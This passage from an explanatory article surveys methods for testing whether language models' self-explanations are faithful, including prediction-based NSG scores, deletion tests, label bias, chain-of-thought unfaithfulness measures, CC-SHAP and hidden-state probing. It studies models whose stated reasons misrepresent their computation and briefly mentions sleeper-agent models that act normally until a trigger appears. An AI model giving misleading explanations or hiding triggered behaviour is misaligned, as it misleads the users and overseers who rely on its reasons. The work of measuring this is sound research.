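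The score depends on how close the test inputs are to the original. For Qwen3-32B, explanations helped less as the number of changed features rose to five, as one would expect if an explanation mainly describes how the model treats cases like the original. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless their test inputs are about equally close. Inputs can also be too close to test an explanation well. Hong and Roth found that when a new question was almost a paraphrase of the old one, many people predicted the same answer and were right, so the explanation could not improve their predictions.

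### Normalized simulatability gain

An improvement of 5 points is modest for a predictor that starts at 50% but impressive for one that starts at 90%. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% gives the same NSG. A score of 100% means the predictor got every prediction right with the explanations, 0% means the explanations didn't change its accuracy, and a negative score means they lowered it.

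The researchers used outside labels to choose the test cases but not to score the predictions. For each patient, they built a set of ten similar records, alternating where possible between records with the patient's label and records with the other label.

This is a weaker safeguard than the one Hase and Bansal used, because a set with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients may still contain few patients the model got wrong. The weakness mattered little in this study because the models made so many mistakes, with average accuracy between 39% and 67% on the six labelled datasets. A predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched the models about that often. The actual predictors matched them 64% to 75% of the time before seeing any explanation, so knowledge of the correct answers can't account for their performance.

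Seeing the model's first answer helped the predictors, and their similarity to the model may have helped too, since they were also language models and might misjudge the same patients in the same way. A predictor that shares the explained model's biases can do well without understanding anything about that model, even on a test balanced by correctness. The baseline controls for this better than the labels do, because the predictor has the same biases with or without the explanation. The prompts also told predictors that they were studying an analyst whose reasoning might differ from their own.

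The main experiment covered 18 explained models and 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets, with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table lists the models with the lowest and highest NSG, along with some larger models. The first column covers only the six datasets with outside labels.

| Explained model | Its own accuracy | Predictors' accuracy without explanations | With explanations | NSG |
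|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.6% | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.8% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 48.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest even though it was right barely more than half the time. Faithfulness and accuracy also diverged in the models' stated confidence, which was a better guide to whether an explanation would be useful than to whether the answer was correct. Explanations improved predictions by 11.9 points when the explained model had stated high confidence, 10.2 points for medium and 4.5 points for low. But only 57% of the high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68% of the low-confidence ones. The low-confidence group is small because the models rarely chose "low".

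Averages also hide failures. On the dilemmas about self-driving cars, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, so its explanations made predictions considerably worse. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. Among the models they list, the rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

"Misleading" may be too strong for some of these cases. The count can include predictors who were already wrong before they read the explanation, and it includes cases where the model departed from its usual answer by chance, which no explanation could have predicted. Still, a doctor who relied on such an explanation would be wrong whatever the cause. On the income questions, these failures were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex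 or age. This suggests that the explanations were less accurate about how the models used ordinary, relevant facts than about the models' social biases.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

Part of the improvement might have nothing to do with the explained model. Without explanations, the predictors expected a new answer too often when the input changed. In cases where the explained model had kept its answer, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have reduced these errors in the same way, even if it came from another source.

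Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The results below cover the three strongest models in each family.

| Explained models | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
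| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The differences are consistent across the families but small. Another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so an NSG of 35% does not measure how much a model knows about itself. The difference in the table does not fully measure that either, because two models that give the same answer often do so for the same reason, in which case one model's explanation is also accurate for the other.

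In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with a low salary would soon leave her job, but they gave different reasons. GPT-5.2's main reason was her short time at the company, up to two years. Sonnet pointed to low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. The researchers then presented a similar employee who had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they had the other model's.

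The advantage could come from a model's access to the written reasoning behind its answer, which an outsider can't see. That doesn't explain the result for the Gemma models, which don't produce such reasoning. Mayne and colleagues suggest in their online summary of the study that the models may have some access to how they reach their answers, or may simply have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. The prediction test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

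### Stronger predictors gain less

Explanations usually help better predictors less. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved Qwen3-32B's predictions from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% on a smaller sample. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement, as these figures give an NSG of 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. An NSG therefore depends on the predictor and test inputs as well as the explained model, so scores from different sets of predictors shouldn't be compared. Rankings of the explained models are safer to compare, because the five predictors largely agreed about which models had the more useful explanations.

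Hong and Roth found the same pattern on StrategyQA, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weaker judge and GPT-4.1 as the stronger one. Chains of reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 30.2 points for the weaker judge and 14.9 for the stronger. Reasons written after the answer raised it by 31.5 and 15.6 points. These gains are much larger than the 4 to 11 points that Mayne and colleagues found, partly because Hong and Roth let the judges decline to guess and counted this as a wrong prediction. The table shows the effect for GPT-4's chains of reasoning, tested on questions that GPT-4 had also written.

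| | Weaker judge, without | Weaker judge, with | Stronger judge, without | Stronger judge, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a guess | 56.6% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Right when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Right overall | 47.6% | 80.7% | 66.0% | 80.9% |

The explanations made both judges much more willing to guess but only slightly more accurate when they did. The judges may have been able to make some of the extra correct guesses without an explanation if forced to choose. If they had tossed a coin whenever they declined to guess, the weaker judge's gain would have fallen from 33 points to about 16, and the stronger judge's from 15 to about 7. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by making students predict every answer.

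### Copying the first answer

A predictor can also go wrong by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer, which Hong and Roth call anchoring. They measured how often each judge's prediction matched the model's original answer, and looked separately at cases where that answer was wrong. In those cases, GPT-4's explanations reduced this copying by 20 to 30 points on related questions written by language models. On questions altered by fixed methods, such as replacing "all" with "some", the reduction was at most 15 points, and in one condition copying increased slightly.

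The results for other explained models were mixed. When the stronger judge read the reasons Llama 3.3 gave after its wrong answers, copying increased for five of the seven question types.

A judge who copies a model's wrong answer may be predicting correctly, because the task is to predict what the model will answer next, and a model that was wrong once may well be wrong again in the same way. The model that treated an elephant as weighing 1 pound was wrong about the macaque and would presumably be wrong about the tiger, so a judge who copied its "no" would be right. Hong and Roth nevertheless treat less copying of wrong answers as an improvement. This assumes that the model will correct itself, which amounts to scoring predictions against the outside label. To find out whether copying was a mistake, an evaluator has to compare each prediction with the model's answer to the new question.

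Hong and Roth did make that comparison for overall accuracy, including in a study with 28 people, who had to guess every time. The participants correctly predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some explanations misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred from it how the model would judge police officers, although the comparison didn't determine the model's answer. The participants' average confidence in their predictions still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

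## Handling answers that are factually wrong

Suppose an evaluator records a model's answers for 100 patients and finds that 40 are wrong. The evaluator can test the explanations of all 100 answers or only those of the 60 correct ones. Scoring against reference answers allows either choice, and some researchers have discarded the wrong answers.

### The unedited review that passes

Madsen and colleagues tested explanations only for inputs that their models had classified correctly, to avoid false passes in the test that uses edited text. Suppose a model classifies a positive film review, "A sinister film that grips from start to finish", as negative. The evaluator wants the sentiment reversed and, knowing that the review is positive, asks the model to make it negative. The model returns the review unchanged and, when re-tested, classifies it as negative again. This matches the sentiment the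 evaluator asked for, so the explanation passes even though the model made no edit.

This happens only because the evaluator took the target from the outside label. With two possible answers, the opposite of the outside label is the answer a mistaken model has already given. If the evaluator instead asks for the opposite of the reference answer, the target becomes "positive" and the unedited review fails.

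| Returned review | Model's new answer | Target "negative" (opposite of the outside label) | Target "positive" (opposite of the reference answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | negative | pass | fail |
| "Sinister" replaced with "delightful" | positive | fail | pass |

The second row shows that the wrong target also makes good explanations fail. The edit identifies the word that caused the model's mistake, so it is a good explanation, but it fails because it moves the answer away from "negative".

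Kalyvas and colleagues took their targets from the reference answers in this way. They had turned random sampling off, so the model's answers didn't vary between runs and unedited text couldn't pass the test. A model whose edits do nothing therefore gets a low score, as it should. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its answer on only 3% of film reviews.

In the tests of word lists and redactions, a pass means that the model answers "unknown", regardless of the outside label, so false passes are not a reason to discard wrong answers from these tests.

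### What discarding does to the score

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its explanations pass the evaluation for 48 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The pass rate is 80% if the evaluator discards the wrong answers and 60% if the evaluator keeps them.

Both figures are correct, but they suit different uses. The 80% is the pass rate for explanations of right answers, which matters if a service shows an explanation only after somebody has confirmed the answer. A doctor who reads the explanation before knowing the diagnosis needs the 60%, which covers both right and wrong answers. Hospital staff investigating missed cases of heart disease need the pass rate for wrong answers, which is 12 out of 40, or 30%.

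The overall rate depends on the model's accuracy as well as its explanations. If *a* is the accuracy, *R* the pass rate for right answers and *W* the pass rate for wrong ones, then:

Overall pass rate = aR + (1 − a)W

The overall rate here is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Suppose a new model is right 90% of the time, with the same *R* (0.8) and *W* (0.3). Its overall rate is 75%, although it explains neither kind of answer any better. An evaluator can compare the two models' explanations by using the same mix of right and wrong answers for both. If the two kinds are weighted equally, each model scores 55%.

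Discarding wrong answers removes this effect of accuracy but makes models harder to compare for another reason. Two models make different mistakes, so they are tested on different inputs. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the remaining inputs may be unbalanced. For example, a test set might contain 300 pairs of sentences, 100 for each of the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". A model that answers "entailment" 80% of the time and each of the other labels 10% of the time, whatever the sentences say, will be right on about 80 entailments, 10 neutral pairs and 10 contradictions. Discarding its wrong answers raises the share of entailments from a third to 80%, so the score mostly reflects how the model explains that one answer.

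Models tend to make mistakes on difficult or unusual inputs, and such inputs may be harder to explain even when the answer is right. A gap like the one between 80% and 30% therefore doesn't show that an answer being wrong makes its explanation worse.

### Models that give the same answer to everything

Fayyaz and colleagues kept every input, noting that discarding those the model answers wrongly can remove more than half of a dataset. It would have done so on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels. On 300 test pairs, Mistral-7B was right 31% of the time, Llama-2-7B 37.7% and Llama-3-8B 38%, while random guessing would give about 33%.

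The researchers blanked out the words that each explanation named and counted how often the answer changed. As controls, they also blanked out randomly chosen words and the entire input. They then trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on 5,000 examples of the task and repeated the tests. The table shows how often the answer changed (the flip rate) on e-SNLI for two of the models. Saliency computes how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word.

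| Words blanked out | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 1.00% | 16.33% | 15.33% | 22.33% |
| Chosen by saliency | 0.00% | 50.00% | 22.00% | 45.00% |
| Chosen at random | 0.33% | 27.00% | 18.00% | 28.33% |
| All of them | 0.00% | 68.67% | 79.00% | 81.33% |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B never changed its answer, even when the whole input was blank. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to label bias, a model's tendency to give the same answer regardless of the input. Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. No list of words can pass a deletion test if the model would give the same answer to a blank input.

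Fine-tuning weakened the bias, and blanking everything then changed 68.67% of Mistral's answers. That is about as much as anyone could expect. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, *d*, to a blank input. Blanking out an input then changes the answer unless it was *d* already, so:

Flip rate with everything blanked out = 1 − share of original answers that were *d*

A model that uses three labels equally often would therefore change its answer 67% of the time.

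The same formula probably explains the odd result for Llama-3-8B. Before fine-tuning, it was almost as inaccurate as Mistral and strongly favoured "entailment", yet it changed 79% of its answers when the input was blank, so it must usually have given blank inputs some other label. Its explanations were still impossible to judge, because deleting the words it had chosen changed its answer slightly less often than deleting random words did. An evaluator who only tested blank inputs might have concluded from the 79% that the deletion test was working, so the control with random words is also needed.

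A low rate of changed answers can also mislead. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims with evidence for or against them, blanking the whole input changed only 1.7% of the untuned Mistral's answers, while blanking random words changed 12.2%. The model did use its input to some extent, but its answer to a blank input was the one it usually gave anyway.

Fayyaz and colleagues call the tests unreliable when label bias is this strong. They are right about comparing explanation methods, since all of them score close to zero. But a flip rate of zero is still a fair assessment of a single explanation. If a model answers "entailment" to everything and then names two words as its reason, those words did not determine the answer.

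Even after fine-tuning, blanking out the words that Mistral and Llama-3 chose changed their answers less often than blanking out random words. Llama-2's chosen words changed its answers more often than random ones did (33% against 26.7%). The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to blank out.

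### Accuracy and flip rate during training

Fayyaz and colleagues also measured accuracy and flip rate over ten rounds of fine-tuning. On e-SNLI the two rose together, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.68 for the three models. On FEVER the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.55. On MedicalBios, a set of about 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations, the correlations were negative, from −0.60 to −0.91.

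The models were right on 83% to 90% of the biographies before fine-tuning, so there was little label bias to remove. Fine-tuning seems to have taught them more clues. One biography mentions surgical training, membership of a surgeons' college and work as a registrar, and a model that recognises all three can still answer "surgeon" after losing one of them. With the words chosen by saliency blanked out, Mistral's flip rate fell from 30.3% before fine-tuning to 15.9% after it. The model may simply have had more evidence left to use, so the lower flip rate doesn't by itself show that the explanations became less faithful.

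Low accuracy is a warning sign that a model may be ignoring its input, which would make its explanations hard to test. But an inaccurate model can still respond to its input. If a model mixed up "positive" and "negative" on every film review, its explanations would be as easy to test as those of a perfect model, even though its accuracy would be 0%. Conversely, a model that answered "no" for every patient would be 95% accurate in a group where 5% have heart disease, but deleting parts of the input would never change its answer.

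Each correlation follows one model through one course of training, so it describes only how that model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations changed during training. It doesn't show that more accurate models explain themselves more faithfully, or that a model explains its right answers more faithfully than its wrong ones. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, though GPT-5.2 also scored close to chance on the heart-disease questions.

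### A faithfulness measure that tracked accuracy

Label bias can also distort tests of written reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and others proposed a measure of how much a model depends on its chain of thought. The evaluator asks each question twice, once with written reasoning and once without, and the unfaithfulness score is the share of questions that get the same answer both times. If the model gives the same answer without the reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification added afterwards. In the family of models they tested, the one with 13 billion parameters had the most faithful reasoning by this measure, ahead of both smaller and larger models.

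Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, using three families of open models on the same eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They also found small models with high unfaithfulness scores, but many of these did no better than chance and gave the same answer twice because they favoured a particular letter.

To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and asked the question again without reasoning. Let *U* be the original score and *N* the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter before and after shuffling. The normalized score is:

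U_norm = U / N

The table applies it to three imaginary models answering questions with four options.

| Model | *U* | *N* | *U* / *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Knows most answers without writing out its reasoning | 90% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Often changes its answer after reasoning | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |

The second and third models follow the content of the options, so they choose the same letter after shuffling only a quarter of the time. The first model looks the least faithful on the original score. After the correction, it has the lowest score of the three.

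After the correction, accuracy accounted for much more of the variation in unfaithfulness, with R² rising from 0.025 to 0.740 (1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line). Models that were better at a task now scored as less faithful. Bentham and colleagues reject the conclusion that their reasoning really is less faithful, and advise against using the measure. They suggest that a capable model may have learned the steps of an argument during training and no longer need to write them out. Its answer would then stay the same without the written reasoning, even if that reasoning explained the answer well.

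Some of the correlation follows from arithmetic, because two correct answers to the same question always match. If a model is right 90% of the time with reasoning and 90% without, its answers must match on at least 80% of the questions, so high accuracy raises the unfaithfulness score. The correction raises it further by dividing by *N*, which falls as a model gets better at following the content of the options. The 0.740 figure is therefore weak evidence about faithfulness in either direction.

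Label bias can also inflate accuracy. Bentham and colleagues note that the correct option is always A in the validation data of TruthfulQA, one of the eight benchmarks. Unless someone shuffles the options, a model that always answers A will get every question right.

### Right and wrong answers judged separately

Bentham and colleagues compared whole models, but later researchers have asked whether correctness and faithfulness go together in individual answers. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had two specialists judge chains of reasoning by four models on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts.

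| | Reasoning judged faithful | Reasoning judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 605 | 185 |
| Answer wrong | 189 | 204 |

The specialists judged the reasoning unfaithful for 52% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. Discarding the wrong answers would have removed more than half of the unfaithful reasoning, along with 189 cases in which the reasoning faithfully showed how the model reached a wrong answer. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee more faithful reasoning. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right more often than Llama-3.1-8B (88.6% versus 75.3%), but a larger share of its reasoning was unfaithful (26% versus 22%).

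The specialists assigned these labels by checking the text for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided evidence, without observing how the models reached their answers. Bad reasoning tends to contain gaps and contradictions whether or not it is faithful, which may partly explain why wrong answers were rated worse.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the released version of this dataset to test how well automatic methods detect unfaithful reasoning. By their counts, which differ from those of Shen and colleagues, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. They scored each method by the probability that it rates a random piece of unfaithful reasoning as more suspicious than a random piece of faithful reasoning, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

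| Method | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the reasoning unfaithful if the answer is wrong | 0.703 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask GPT-4o-mini to judge the reasoning | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Delete each step and measure the effect on the answer | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The first method needs the outside labels and doesn't use the reasoning, but it did at least as well as every purely algorithmic method in the study. A high score on all answers can therefore come largely from detecting mistakes. Scoring right and wrong answers separately removes this advantage, because correctness doesn't vary within either group. GPT-4o-mini still did better than chance in both groups, but much worse on the wrong answers. It scored 0.830 on the right answers, so the researchers would have missed this weakness if they had discarded the wrong ones.

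The deletion method, which treats reasoning as faithful if removing a step changes the answer, did worse than guessing, especially on correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer stays the same and the method marks its reasoning as unfaithful. The biographies in MedicalBios raised the same difficulty because they contained spare clues, so removing one might not change the answer.

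Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists may well have known which answers were right when they judged the reasoning. That knowledge could explain part of the link between wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning. The researchers partly addressed this by planting hints and using a model's change of answer as the label, so that no person had to judge. The deletion method again did worse than guessing. However, the comparison cases were problems that the models could solve without a hint, so the models would be expected to recover from a missing step.

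A faithfulness measure doesn't have to track accuracy, and the one that Liu and colleagues applied to written reasoning showed no consistent link with it. This is reassuring but only weak evidence that the measure works, because random scores would be unrelated to accuracy too. In a better test, the researchers gave models an answer, said that an expert had endorsed it, and told them not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the final answer rose on all three datasets.

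### What to report

An evaluator can keep the wrong answers and still show readers how far they affect the result. This takes four steps:

1. Count how often the model gives each answer to the unedited inputs, and compare the counts with the outside labels. Shuffle the options of multiple-choice questions first, so that a preference for one letter is visible.
2. Blank out the entire input, keeping the question and the permitted answers, and count how many answers change. Repeat this with randomly chosen words, as many as the explanation names.
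3. If the explanations are edited inputs, take each target from the reference answer.
4. Report the scores for right and wrong answers separately, with the number of cases in each group, and then the overall score.

For the 100 patients, of whom 50 are ill, the main results might look like this:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered "no" | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Model answered "yes" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
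| Answer changed when the description was blank | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Edited description got the opposite answer | 48 (80%) | 12 (30%) | 60 (60%) |

The model is biased towards "no", which it answered for 70 patients although only 50 are healthy. In this example, blanking the description changed all 30 "yes" answers and no others, so the model answers "no" when it is given no information about a patient.

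This affects how the evaluator should test the explanation for the man in his forties. If the model still answers "no" after the evaluator deletes his age, his age may have been irrelevant, or the model may have fallen back on its usual answer. Changing his age to 65 is a better test because it gives the model a possible reason to say "yes".

The number of cases matters as much as the percentages. Twelve passes in 40 cases give a pass rate of 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A very accurate model may give too few wrong answers for a usable figure, and the evaluator should then report that the explanations of its mistakes remain untested.

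## What matching outputs cannot show about the model's reasons

Deletion tests, planted hints and prediction tests all compare one output of the model with another. They can detect a false explanation that conflicts with an answer, but they are less reliable when the explanation happens to fit every answer the evaluator collected.

### Two rules with the same answers

Two hypothetical models answer the heart-disease question. Model A answers "yes" if the patient is 50 or older, and ignores everything else. Model B answers "yes" if the patient is 50 or older or has high cholesterol. Both answer "no" for the man in his forties and give the same explanation: "He is under 50, and I go by age alone."

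| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, normal cholesterol | no | no |
| Aged 45, normal cholesterol | no | no |
| Aged 55, normal cholesterol | yes | yes |
| Aged 65, normal cholesterol | yes | yes |
| Aged 45, high cholesterol | no | yes |

An evaluator who changes only the man's age will see the first four rows. The explanation fits all eight answers in those rows, but it is true of model A and false of model B, and only the last row distinguishes the two models.

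*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that existing faithfulness tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The parts of a network that produce the answer and the explanation might have little in common, and their outputs could still agree. A failed test can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but a pass is only provisional, because someone may later find an edit that brings out a contradiction. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tests to a policeman questioning a suspect for hours, when they want something closer to a lie detector.

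They also ran eight existing tests on 11 open models, and the results varied widely. On sentence pairs from e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations were rated faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, ignored both planted hints and mistakes planted in its reasoning. It scored 100% on the hint test, which counts ignoring the change as a pass, and 0% on the mistake test, which counts it as a failure.

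These results show that the tests don't all measure the same thing, but they don't settle whether any of them measures faithfulness. The claim that none does has to rest on the argument about pathways inside the network.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which compares how the input contributes to the answer with how it contributes to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, the method of dividing credit among input features that also appears in the dispute over waist and BMI. The calculation has four steps:

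1. Hide different combinations of the input's tokens, and work out from the model's probabilities how much each token contributed to the answer.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation.
3. Turn the contributions into shares, so that the answer and the explanation are comparable, and average the shares over the explanation's tokens.
4. Measure how similar the two sets of shares are.

If φ_j is the Shapley value of input token *j* for one output token, its share is:

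r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|

For an explanation of *T* tokens, the average share is c_j = (1/T) Σ_t |r_j^t|. The final score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they are in the same proportions and falls as they diverge. Here is an invented example with three parts of the patient description:

| | Age | Chest pain | ST segment | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares for the answer "no" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
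| Shares for explanation 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Shares for explanation 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

The measure has practical advantages. Nobody has to design an edit or judge whether an explanation mentions a hint, and the scores varied little when the researchers repeated the test. Chat models generally scored higher than the same models before chat training, but model size made no clear difference.

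CC-SHAP assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the input in the same way as the answer did, which is doubtful even for honest explanations. A model that answered on age alone might reasonably add that the man's ECG is normal, and the ECG would then contribute to the explanation but not to the answer. The score also does not measure what the explanation asserts. "His age made no difference" would draw heavily on the words that give his age, so it could score well for an answer that depended on age.

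CC-SHAP does not inspect the network either. It computes Shapley values from the probabilities a model gives when some tokens are hidden, so two models that gave the same probabilities for every masked input would get the same score, even if their internal computations differed. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure still tests self-consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's workings.

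The researchers' method is also slow, taking about four minutes per example, and it requires token probabilities that many commercial services don't reveal. Even then, the result is an approximation, because an input of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ combinations of hidden tokens and the method samples only 201 of them.

### Testing more widely

Defenders of output tests can answer that the evaluator of models A and B stopped too early, because one more patient, aged 45 with high cholesterol, would have exposed model B. When the possible inputs are few enough to list, as with the 1,936 patients that Mayne and colleagues used in 2025, an evaluator can try them all and find every difference in behaviour.

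Nobody can list every possible input when the inputs are ordinary text, and it may take years for anyone to think of the one that reveals what a model relies on. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These systems did well on complete pairs, and researchers took some time to discover that the systems could often answer correctly without seeing the first sentence.

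Evaluators can also edit the stated reasons instead of the input. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) does this for models that write a structured intermediate result before the decision, such as a completed checklist that determines the verdict by a fixed rule. If the verdict matches the checklist, the model is self-consistent, but it may have reached the verdict by a shortcut from the original input. The evaluator therefore edits the checklist and tests whether the verdict changes as the rule requires. Only cases that pass both checks count as strongly faithful. Passing both by coincidence is much harder than matching the checklist alone, but the method requires reasons that come before the answer and imply exactly one verdict.

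Even a model's answers to every input do not show how it reaches them. Suppose model C looks only at the first digit of a patient's age and answers "no" if it is 4 or less. If the hospital treats only people aged 10 to 99, C will always give the same answer as model A, which compares the age with 50.

### When prediction is enough

A doctor may not care about the difference between models A and C, because the doctor can use the explanation "He is under 50" to predict either model's answer for any patient who could walk in. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) takes this position and cites several user studies to support the view that useful explanations help people predict what a model will do.

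Prediction is a reasonable goal as long as future cases resemble the tested ones. A doctor who had seen only patients with normal cholesterol would predict model B's answers perfectly until the hospital opened a cholesterol clinic. The worst case is a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Its explanations could support correct predictions as long as the trigger was absent.

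Some people also need to know how the model reaches its answers. An engineer who wants to stop a model from using cholesterol has to know where and how the model uses it, and a table of correct predictions doesn't help much with that.

Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models and found that a model's own explanations supported slightly better predictions of its behaviour than other models' explanations did. This answers the charge that self-explanations are generic stories. It does not answer the objection about inner processes, because an explanation can help predict what a model does without describing the process that produces it. In the same way, a person may know that they are bad-tempered before lunch without knowing anything about blood sugar.

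### Sam Cooke and Louis Armstrong

If outputs can't show why a model gave an answer, researchers can examine its internal computations instead. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) compare a model's written explanation with what they can read from its hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token at each layer.

Their clearest cases are questions that take two steps. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then recall that Bergman was Swedish. Bergman is the bridge between the question and the answer. The procedure has three steps:

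1. A second language model reads the explanation and extracts the bridge it names.
2. A tool called Patchscopes copies hidden states from the original run into a new prompt, which asks the model to say briefly what they represent.
3. If the named bridge turns up in any of these descriptions, the explanation counts as faithful.

In one case the model wrongly answered "Jobete Music", and its explanation named Sam Cooke as the bridge. Sam Cooke appeared nowhere in the decoded states, but Louis Armstrong, the correct bridge, appeared at two neighbouring layers. A test that compared the explanation only with the outside label would have recorded a wrong answer with a wrong reason. The hidden states suggest that the model had found the right musician but did not use that information properly or report it.

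This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers decoded seven layers at one position in the text, chosen because earlier work had found bridges there. Sam Cooke might have been represented somewhere else, or in a form that Patchscopes failed to decode. Finding Armstrong in the hidden states also doesn't prove that the representation of Armstrong contributed to the answer "Jobete Music".

The same uncertainty affects the overall results, which cover 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers per model.

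| Model | Accuracy on the full dataset | Explanations rated faithful, right answers | Explanations rated faithful, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Even when the answer was right, the decoded states contained the correct bridge only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest the models may have used shortcuts, such as a direct association between a film and a country. The tool may also have missed some bridges, and the experiment can't show how many.

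For classification tasks, a stronger method tests cause and effect. It finds a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a concept such as "financial markets", subtracts it in increasing amounts, and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. The score is the share of concepts in the explanation that make a difference, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation is complete. An explanation could score 100% by naming one minor concept that affected the answer and leaving out the decisive one.

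*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies a similar idea to written reasoning. It identifies internal concepts that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, then removes them from the direct run and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. The removal tests whether the concepts affect the answer, since they could be active in both runs without doing so.

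All of this requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator can't apply it to a model available only through a company's service. Someone also has to choose which layers to examine and, for the classification method, supply a list of concepts with labelled examples. Bhan and colleagues still relied on outputs to check whether NeuroFaith's verdicts were useful. They gave models the missing fact for one of the two steps, or changed the second step of the question, and tested whether explanations rated faithful were better at locating the weak point in the model's reasoning. On 352 questions, NeuroFaith did better than the older methods in six of nine comparisons, though in one of those six all the methods scored poorly.

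### Birds with removable wings

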